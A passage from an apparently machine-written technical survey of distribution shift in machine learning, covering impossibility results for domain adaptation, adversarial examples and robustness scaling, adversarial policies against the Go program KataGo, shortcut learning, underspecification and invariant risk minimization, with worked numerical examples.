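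In one possible world, every even number has the label 0, and in another, every even number has the label 1. Covariate shift holds in both, because no number occurs under both P and Q and so none has two different labels. The learner receives the same data in both worlds: odd numbers labelled 0 and even numbers without labels. Whatever it predicts for an even number is wrong in one of the worlds, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. It is therefore wrong at least half the time on average in at least one world, however many examples it has. Assuming a small λ would rule out the second world, since λ is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, but nothing in the data supports that assumption.

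The construction for dissimilar inputs uses numbers between 0 and 1. P is uniform, and its labels are 1 up to 0.97, then 0 up to 0.99, then 1 again. All of Q's inputs lie above 0.99, where P and Q again draw from alternating points, so covariate shift holds whether Q's labels are all 1 or all 0. If they are all 1, the rule that always answers 1 is wrong on 2% of P and none of Q. If they are all 0, the rule that answers 1 up to 0.97 and 0 above it is wrong on 1% of P and none of Q. The joint error λ is therefore at most 2% in both cases, yet the learner cannot tell which case it is in. A small λ is of little help because only 1% of P lies in the region that contains all of Q, so a rule can be wrong on that whole region and add only 1% to its error on P.

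In the same example, reweighting can greatly reduce a learner's error on Q or greatly increase it. Unweighted training picks the threshold at 0.97, which has the lowest error on P. Reweighting the training data to resemble Q puts all the weight on examples above 0.99, whose labels are 1. The table gives the error on Q when training data is plentiful.

| Q's true labels | Unweighted training | Reweighted training |
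|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0% | 100% |

When Q's labels are all 0, the Ben-David bound is about 100%, although unweighted training makes no errors at all on Q.

P and Q here never produce the same input, whereas real distributions may overlap. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the outcome would be the same if each missing point had a very small probability, because a sample of realistic size would rarely include those points. The theorems also assume that the learner has to answer every case, and a learner that may decline some cases can have stronger guarantees.

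Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, made the assumptions much stronger. Covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as probable under P as under Q, and the learner knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect rule for Q. They proved that for some such classes, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the number of labelled examples from P plus the number of unlabelled inputs from Q is below

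√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N),

where N is the number of possible inputs. With ε and δ both 10%, this is about 25,000 for 30 yes-or-no attributes, and more than 10^60 for black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels. If labelled examples from Q were available, about 30 would be enough to learn a threshold rule, which also belongs to a class of VC dimension 1.

The square root is familiar from the birthday problem. Two samples from N equally likely inputs rarely share an input until their sizes approach √N. Until then, the learner can infer nothing definite about the inputs in one sample from the labels in the other. Ben-David and Urner also found settings where nearly √N examples are enough, and most of them can be unlabelled inputs from Q, which are usually easy to obtain.

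Other assumptions make the problem much easier. If the class contains a perfect rule for P instead of Q, the learner can make its error on P arbitrarily small, and the error on Q is at most twice as large. Ben-David's 2012 overview also describes a guarantee for giving each new case the label of its nearest neighbour in the training data, provided that labels rarely change between close neighbours and that P is not too sparse where Q is dense. The error bound includes a term proportional to m^(−1/(k+1)) for m examples with k inputs each. With 10 inputs, halving this term takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as many examples.

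All of these impossibility results concern the worst case. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) object in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that this gives too much importance to rare, difficult problems. They instead assign a probability to each combination of P, Q and labelling rule, and use entropy to measure how uncertain Q's labels remain once the learner has seen its data. They prove that this entropy sets a lower limit on any learner's average error. If the two worlds with the even numbers are equally likely, 1 bit of uncertainty remains per label and every learner has an average error of 50%. If the world where all labels are 0 has a probability of 99%, about 0.08 bits remain, and always answering 0 has an average error of 1%. This is a sensible way to describe a problem's typical difficulty, but someone has to supply the probabilities, and the data cannot confirm them because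 both worlds produce the same data.

### Making P and Q look alike

The Ben-David bound also inspired a popular family of methods. Since d depends on how the inputs are represented, a network can reduce it by learning features whose distribution is nearly the same under P and Q. In a domain-adversarial network, one component turns an input into features, another predicts the label from them, and a discriminator classifies them as coming from P or Q. Training adjusts the features to make the label predictions on P accurate and the discriminator's classifications inaccurate, which reduces both R_P and d.

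Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed with a small example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that this can increase the error on Q. Let P be uniform between −1 and 0, with the label 1 above −1/2 and 0 below. Let Q be uniform between 1 and 2, with the label 1 below 3/2 and 0 above. The rule that assigns 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere makes no errors on either distribution, so λ is 0.

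Adding 1 to every negative input and subtracting 1 from every positive one makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can separate them. But −0.25, labeled 1, and 1.75, labeled 0, both become 0.75. The labels conflict in this way at every point, where any rule based on the new feature must be right about one distribution and wrong about the other. A rule with no errors on P is therefore wrong about all of Q. Without the transformation, even the crude rule "1 above −1/2" would have been right about half of Q.

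The bound still holds because the transformation has raised λ from 0 to 1, but the user would see only that R_P and d had fallen to 0.

If the proportions of the labels differ between P and Q but the features have the same distribution, any classifier based on those features must make some errors. Suppose 10% of patients are ill under P and 50% under Q. A classifier that diagnoses a share s of patients as ill under P must diagnose the same share under Q. Its error rate is therefore at least the difference between s and 10% on P, and at least the difference between s and 50% on Q. The two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points, so a classifier that is perfect on P is wrong about at least 40% of cases from Q. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this sum that also covers features that match only approximately, but for this example their bound is weaker, at about 7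 points.

They also trained domain-adversarial networks to recognise digits in one collection of images and tested them on another, for four pairs drawn from three collections. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly in the first ten or so training steps and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the training images kept rising. The theory predicts this pattern because the digits occur in different proportions in the three collections. The experiment doesn't prove that the proportions were the cause, since a network can also match the wrong digits with each other when the proportions are equal.

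### Conditions that have not occurred yet

In the impossibility theorems, the learner at least has unlabelled inputs from Q. In forecasting, Q may include conditions that have not occurred yet. Poudel's *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (June 2026) considers a world that switches between calm and crisis. If a model's training data come only from calm periods, part of its future error depends on inputs that occur only in a crisis.

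Suppose the next period is a crisis with probability c, and a fraction u of the inputs in a crisis never occur in calm periods. As with the even numbers, take two worlds that are identical in calm periods but have opposite labels for those inputs. In at least one of them, the learner's expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least cu/2, however much calm data it has. For c = 5% and u = 40%, that is one percentage point on average, and 20 points if the crisis actually comes. (Poudel states a limit twice as high, but the proof makes an error of a factor of two in calculating the divergence.)

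Poudel also tested models that predict whether a stock index will rise or fall the next day, using 25 years of daily prices for ten indices. A classifier could separate calm days from crisis days almost perfectly. A penalty equal to this separability times the change in the share of crisis days had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the change in the models' error. However, the change in error was defined as the change in the share of crisis days times the difference between the error rates on crisis and calm days. The two quantities therefore share a factor, which makes their correlation less impressive.

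When Poudel calculated the penalty from training data alone, the correlation fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. That version replaced the share of crisis days over the next two years with the estimated daily chance of entering a crisis, a different quantity. The result shows only that this forecast failed, and a better one might work.

### What one can measure without labels from Q

Because λ is unobservable, Zhao and colleagues proposed a bound that replaces it with the average difference between the labelling rules under P and Q. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* offers a substitute for that difference, which is undefined where the supports do not overlap. It pairs inputs from P with inputs from Q so that the total distance between partners is about as small as possible, a technique known as optimal transport. The average distance between partners measures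 covariate shift, and the average difference between their labels measures concept shift. For absolute error, the bound is

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + L × (average distance) + (average label difference),

where L is the most that the model's prediction can change per unit of distance.

Suppose a model that predicts children's heights is trained on ages 5 to 10 and used on ages 10 to 15. Children grow exactly 6 centimetres a year at every age, and the model has learned this rule. Paired children from the two age groups are 5 years apart on average, so the distance term is 6 × 5 = 30 centimetres. Their heights also differ by 30 centimetres on average, which the definition counts as concept shift even though the rule has not changed. The bound is therefore 60 centimetres, although the model makes no errors. The new measure is well defined, but it does not distinguish a changed rule from an unchanged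 rule applied to new inputs.

In tests on enzymes from 120 families that a model had not trained on, the estimated bound followed the actual error closely, and most of the loss came from concept shift. On pictures in different artistic styles, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error. Estimating the concept shift in these tests required labels from Q, so the method is better suited to explaining a failure than to predicting one.

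| Quantity | Can one estimate it without labels from Q? |
|---|---|
| Error on P | Yes, from labelled examples of P |
| Importance weights | Yes, where the supports overlap |
| Divergence d, or discrepancy | Yes, given enough inputs from both distributions |
| Transport distance between inputs | Yes |
| Whether P(y \| x) has changed | No |
| Joint error λ | No, apart from a minimum set by the error on P |
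| Transport measure of concept shift | No |

A user who has labelled cases from Q can estimate R_Q directly. With 1,000 such cases chosen at random, the observed error rate is within 4.3 percentage points of R_Q with at least 95% confidence, whatever the relationship between P and Q.

A few labels from Q can also improve training. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) studied learners that minimise α times the error on labelled cases from Q plus (1 − α) times the error on those from P. Apart from sampling error, this weighted error differs from the true error on Q by at most (1 − α)(d/2 + λ). If d/2 + λ is 20 percentage points, setting α to 0.5 reduces this limit to 10, but a higher α makes the learner depend more on the small sample from Q. In their experiments on sentiment classification, intermediate values of α could do better than using only one source of data or weighting every example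 equally.

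## Adversarial examples and brittleness (from 2013)

A random sample of labelled cases from Q measures a model's average error on Q, but it will almost never include adversarial examples, which are rare inputs that someone has picked because the model gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that such inputs can lie extremely close to ordinary ones. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for small changes to the pixels that would make the network misclassify them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. Networks with other architectures, or trained on other subsets of the data, often misclassified the same altered images.

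This differs from the shifts described so far. When a telephone service gains more children as callers, the new mix of calls is the same whichever speech recogniser the company uses. An adversary's distribution depends on the model. It replaces each input x with x + δ, where δ is whichever change in a permitted set Δ gives that model the highest loss. The model's average loss on these inputs is its robust risk,

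E[max over δ in Δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)],

and its robust accuracy is the share of cases it gets right under every permitted change. Usually Δ contains all changes that move no single input by more than some small ε. A model can have a very low R_P and a robust risk near 100%, because the altered inputs may have almost no probability under P. Retraining the model also changes which δ is worst, so examples from today's adversary may not represent tomorrow's.

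### Many small changes in one direction

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in small, improbable pockets of the input space. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simpler explanation that needs only a linear model. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, and the average absolute weight is 0.1. Lowering each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raising each input with a negative weight by 0.01 all pushes the score down, by a total of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0. This can take a logistic classifier from a score of 0.5 (62% confidence in the right answer) to −0.5 (38%).

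Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.1, random changes of plus or minus 0.01 typically move the score by about √1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.03. With n inputs, the worst-case change moves the score about √n times as far as a typical random one, which is about 32 times for the 1,000 inputs here and nearly 400 times for a photograph with 150,000 colour values. A model can therefore perform well on inputs with random noise and still fail when a change of the same size is chosen to move the score as far as possible.

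Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, using the slope of the network's loss to choose whether to brighten or darken it. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training, which includes altered digits in the training data, reduced the error to 17.9%, while training with random noise left it at 86% or more. The linear view also helps explain why different models make the same mistakes. When the deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

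The linear explanation of adversarial examples is incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured where a network's linear pieces begin and end. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This means the network isn't linear near the image, although Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed it was. Small effects may still add up, because a function made of many linear pieces can have a steady overall slope.

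### Predictive but fragile features

The linear explanation leaves open why training produces weights that an adversary can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the weights pick up real patterns that people cannot see. For labels y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every x. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

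They tested this by relabelling images. They might take a photograph of a dog, alter it slightly so that a standard network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks completely mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
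|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class given another class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most striking because the labels on those images contradict their visible content. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would classify every dog in the test set as a cat. The network can only have reached 43.7% by using the faint patterns that the alterations added, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

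This is strong evidence that some adversarial examples exploit predictive features. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that all of them do. Another researcher has constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn anything useful about ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful in a wider sense, since the experiment extracted them from supervised classifiers. These features resemble the shortcuts that fail under natural shifts, except that they keep working on new photographs until someone deliberately alters the photographs.

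### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If fragile features are predictive, a model that ignores them may become less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this must happen in an artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1. One sturdy feature equals y 95% of the time, and d weak features are each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time, but their average does so 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the weak features' means from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely affects the sturdy feature, which is either +1 or −1.

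No cleverer rule avoids the problem. After the attack, the weak features are distributed as they normally are under the opposite label, so only the sturdy feature distinguishes an attacked case from an ordinary case with that opposite label. Any given input is therefore at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely in the attacked case as in the ordinary one. This means a rule that is wrong on a fraction δ of ordinary cases is right on at most 19δ of attacked ones. A rule with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Using the sturdy feature alone gives 95% ordinary and robust accuracy.

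The theorem assumes that the adversary can reverse all the weak features at once and that the sturdy feature is imperfect. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples under its definition. The objection has some merit, because someone who knew the distribution but didn't know about the attack would almost always give the altered input the opposite label too. By contrast, a person shown an altered photograph of a dog still sees a dog.

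In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in real image collections. On a scale from 0 to 1, any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, while the usual adversary may change each value by at most 0.031. If all possible images of different classes are at least 0.062 apart, a rule that picks the nearest class can be both perfectly accurate and robust. An altered cat image is then within 0.031 of a possible cat image and at least 0.031 from every possible dog image.

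That rule requires the set of all possible cat images, which no training set contains. Like the universal approximation theorem, the result only proves that a good function exists. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on new ones, and randomly switching off units during training (dropout) narrowed this gap for two of the methods.

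### More data, or more computation

A large gap between training and test accuracy usually means that the learner has too few examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task in which robustness greatly increases the number needed. The task has two classes, each normally distributed around a centre, and one centre is the negative of the other.

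Suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner uses one training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. On new cases, the score in favour of the right class averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute value is about 4. An adversary who shifts each input by 0.5 can therefore lower the score by about 10,000 × 0.5 × 4 = 20,000, which reverses nearly every answer. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise in the weights falls to 0.5 and their average absolute value to about 1. The same adversary then lowers the score by only about 5,000, and the answers stay correct.

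Schmidt and colleagues studied normally distributed classes with unknown centres and noise proportional to the fourth root of d. They proved that one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but that for robust accuracy every algorithm needs a number of examples that grows as ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor. This result does not hold for all kinds of data. When every input value is either −1 or +1, a learner can remove small changes by rounding and needs hardly any extra examples. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and by 2018 networks already had about 90% robust accuracy on them. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified all its training images correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on new images was only 47%.

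Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubt that a lack of data is the main obstacle to robustness. If one of N candidate rules is robust, about log N examples are enough to identify it, but finding it may take too much computation. They constructed a task in which an accurate rule is easy to find and a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust one. Any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent and most other methods do, needs exponentially many such averages to find the robust rule.

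Their proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture, but it covers only this type of algorithm. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened the result using a standard cryptographic assumption, the same kind that made the encrypted labels in the section on bounded rationality impossible to learn. Both tasks are artificial, and neither proof implies that recognising photographs is equally hard.

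### The law of robustness

The size of the network may also matter. A function cannot react sharply to a tiny alteration if its Lipschitz constant L, the maximum rate at which its output changes, is small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on L for a model with p parameters that fits n examples with d inputs each. Let σ² be the average squared error that label noise makes unavoidable on new cases, and suppose the model's training error is lower than this by an amount g. Then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

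L ≥ (g/σ) × √(nd/p).

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n points in d dimensions. To fit them with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d, a model needs about n times d parameters. For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is about 47 million parameters instead of 60,000.

The proof requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which any function with a small L is close to its average value on nearly all inputs. High-dimensional normal distributions satisfy it. To match n random labels of +1 and −1, such a function must be far from its average on many examples, which happens with a probability of only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

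The theorem also assumes noisy labels, parameters of limited size and outputs that vary smoothly with the parameters. The limit does not apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. Later theorists extended the law from squared error to common classification losses, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

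Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so they replaced the pixel count of 784 with an effective dimension of 15 to 150 and predicted that 1 to 10 million parameters would be needed. Similar reasoning for ImageNet gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times the size of the robust networks of the time. They call these estimates highly speculative. The law also gives only a necessary condition for robustness, so a network of that size could still be fragile.

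### Robust accuracy in 2026

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 models on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for robust image classifiers, with ordinary models. The table gives the most robust model on each of three benchmarks. The adversary may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by up to 8 on the CIFAR images and up to 4 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
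|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is well above the 47% of 2018. Better models may exist elsewhere, since the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024. The true robust accuracies could also be lower than listed, because the leaderboard uses a fixed set of four attacks and another might succeed where they fail. Part of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from the best ordinary models using different architectures from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models with the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

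Larger networks and more data improve robustness only slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 300 million synthetic training images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. From the trend across many models, they predicted robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10^30 operations.

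They also showed people some of the altered images and estimated that human accuracy would be about 90% too, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer matched their original labels. The study was small, but it complicates the argument from separated classes. Photographs of cats and dogs may be far apart in a dataset, yet a permitted change can produce an image that is no longer clearly either. A model could then score 100% on this benchmark only by giving some answers that people reject.

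### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go avoids this ambiguity, since the rules determine who has won. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned mainly by playing against itself and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it lost to human amateurs. It won by steering games into unusual positions in which KataGo made serious blunders. Human experts learned to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs in the same way.

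Self-play trains a player on positions that arise between two copies of itself, and a very different opponent can lead the game to positions outside that distribution. More search helped only partly. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. KataGo's search uses its own network to judge those positions, so a long search may not correct a consistent error in the network.

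KataGo's developer later added adversarial positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. After further retraining, the May 2024 version examined 65,536 positions per move and still lost 56% of its games to another adversary. The adversaries' lower win rates suggest that retraining made successful attacks harder to find but did not remove the weakness.

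## Shortcuts, underspecification and the search for stable features (from 2016)

KataGo lost because an opponent searched for positions that its network misjudged. Many models fail without an opponent because they have learned a shortcut. A shortcut is a rule that predicts well under P by using a feature whose link to the answer can break under Q, for example when the model is moved to another hospital.

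### Why training picks the wrong feature

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a simple example called Colored MNIST. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They reversed a random 25% of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts its label correctly 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the label more often in some environments (sets of data collected under the same conditions) than in others.

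| Environment | Shape is right | Colour is right |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

If the two training environments are equally large, colour is right in 85% of training cases. Colour is right and shape is wrong in 0.85 × 0.25, or 21%, of training cases, while shape is right and colour is wrong in only 0.15 × 0.75, or 11%. Colour is therefore right more often when the two disagree, so the rule with the lowest risk under P uses colour alone. That rule is right in only 10% of test cases.

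An ordinary network reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment. A network given the same digits in grey reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar problem in chest X-rays. They trained a network on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

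A rule that uses only the hospital does well on this mixture. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other scans came from the NIH. Scoring every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan therefore correctly ranks 73% of pairs of one pneumonia case and one other scan, and counting ties as half brings the AUC to about 0.86. A network could easily learn this rule, since the researchers trained one that correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of scans from these two sources.

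| Scans used to test the pneumonia model | AUC |
|---|---|
| New scans from both training hospitals | 0.931 |
| New scans from Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| New scans from the NIH only | 0.733 |
| Scans from Indiana University's hospitals | 0.815 |

Knowing the hospital doesn't help to distinguish between scans from the same hospital, and the AUC within one hospital was much lower. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia, but it is higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 that models trained on a single hospital's data reached there. Pooling the data may therefore have helped in Indiana, although it made the score on the training hospitals misleading.

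To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues varied the difference between hospitals in the training data while keeping the overall rate the same. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new scans from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model's score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

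### When the shortcut is only equally good

In both examples, the shortcut improves predictions under P. In other cases, the shortcut predicts no better than the intended rule, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would therefore fit the data.

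The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. No test on data from P could have revealed this, because all three rules pass every such test. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used position in this way. Shape is the correct answer because people intended it, as they intend "green" rather than "grue", and not because of anything in the data.

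Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks tend towards simple rules. This simplicity bias can favour the shortcut because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, an incidental feature is often easier to detect than the intended one.

A small version of one of their examples shows the mechanism. Suppose y has a cause x1, which always equals y/10, and an effect x2, which equals 10y in training. A linear rule w1x1 + w2x2 fits every training case if w1/10 + 10w2 = 1. It can do this using only the cause, with w1 = 10, or only the effect, with w2 = 0.1. Gradient descent starting from zero weights converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, w1 ≈ 0.001 and w2 ≈ 0.1, which relies almost entirely on the effect. If x2 later becomes −10y, the rule predicts about −y instead of y.

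Each of the two simplest rules uses one feature, so the sparsity condition of Aaronson and colleagues does not favour either. How much gradient descent relies on each feature also depends on the units. If the data file stored x1 as a number a thousand times larger, gradient descent would rely almost entirely on the cause.

Image classifiers also tend to rely on easily detected features. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Texture is usually enough to identify an object in the standard image collections, so training does little to make a network learn the object's overall shape as well. The researchers add that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many such shortcuts.

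### Equal scores, different models

Underspecification means that many models do equally well under P but differ under Q. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) begins with a standard model of epidemics. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in an epidemic, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference.

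For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give early growth of 0.2 per day. The model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 1.5% with the second. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, so the pair that gradient descent returns depends on where it starts.

D'Amour and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

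| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images also did little to predict which copies would do best on the altered ones. However, the differences between copies were small compared with the average fall in accuracy, from 75.9% to 19.7%. Every copy did badly on pixelated images, so the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Changing the seed may also miss much of the underspecification, because it samples only a few of the models that fit the data equally well.

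The effect appeared in practical applications too. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. One hundred copies of a language model that worked out which person a pronoun refers to all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. The researchers then used sentences in which the pronoun could refer to someone named by profession, and measured how closely each copy's preference for "he" or "she" followed the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so the copies relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees despite their similar scores on the standard test.

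Underspecification is in one way easier to deal with than the problem in Colored MNIST, where a model that ignores colour loses ten percentage points of accuracy in training. With underspecification, a developer who has several equally accurate models and knows which stress test to run can pick the model that does best on it and lose almost no accuracy under P.

### Using several environments

In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction, a method for finding relationships that stay the same across environments. They reasoned that the way an outcome depends on its direct causes should not change when other parts of the system do.

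Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three quantities. X1 has variance v, Y equals X1 plus noise with variance v, and X2 equals Y plus noise with variance 1. So X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect. The table gives the linear regression coefficients for predicting Y in two environments.

| Inputs | Coefficients when v = 10 | Coefficients when v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
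| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X1 has the same coefficient in both environments. It is less accurate than the regression on both inputs, but it is safer. If someone later fixes X2 at 1,000, Y does not change, but the regressions on both inputs would overestimate it by more than 900.

Invariant causal prediction tries each subset of the inputs, fits a regression in each environment, and keeps the subsets whose errors have the same distribution in all of them. It would reject even X1 here, because the noise in Y has a different variance in each environment. The number of subsets doubles with each new input, so 20 inputs give about a million. With images, the useful variables are the objects in the picture rather than the individual pixels.

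Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was the response of Arjovsky and colleagues to these limits. It splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The objective is to choose Φ and w to

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every training environment e.

In Colored MNIST, a classifier that sees only colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second. Only the confidence differs, since following the colour gives the most accurate yes-or-no answers in both. But because of that difference, no single colour-only classifier is best in both environments, so the condition rules out colour alone. A classifier that sees only shape should be 75% confident in both, so shape satisfies the condition.

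Solving this problem exactly is hard, so in practice IRM uses a penalty. It multiplies the model's output by a number w and measures how quickly the loss in each environment would change as w moves away from 1. The quantity to minimise is

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

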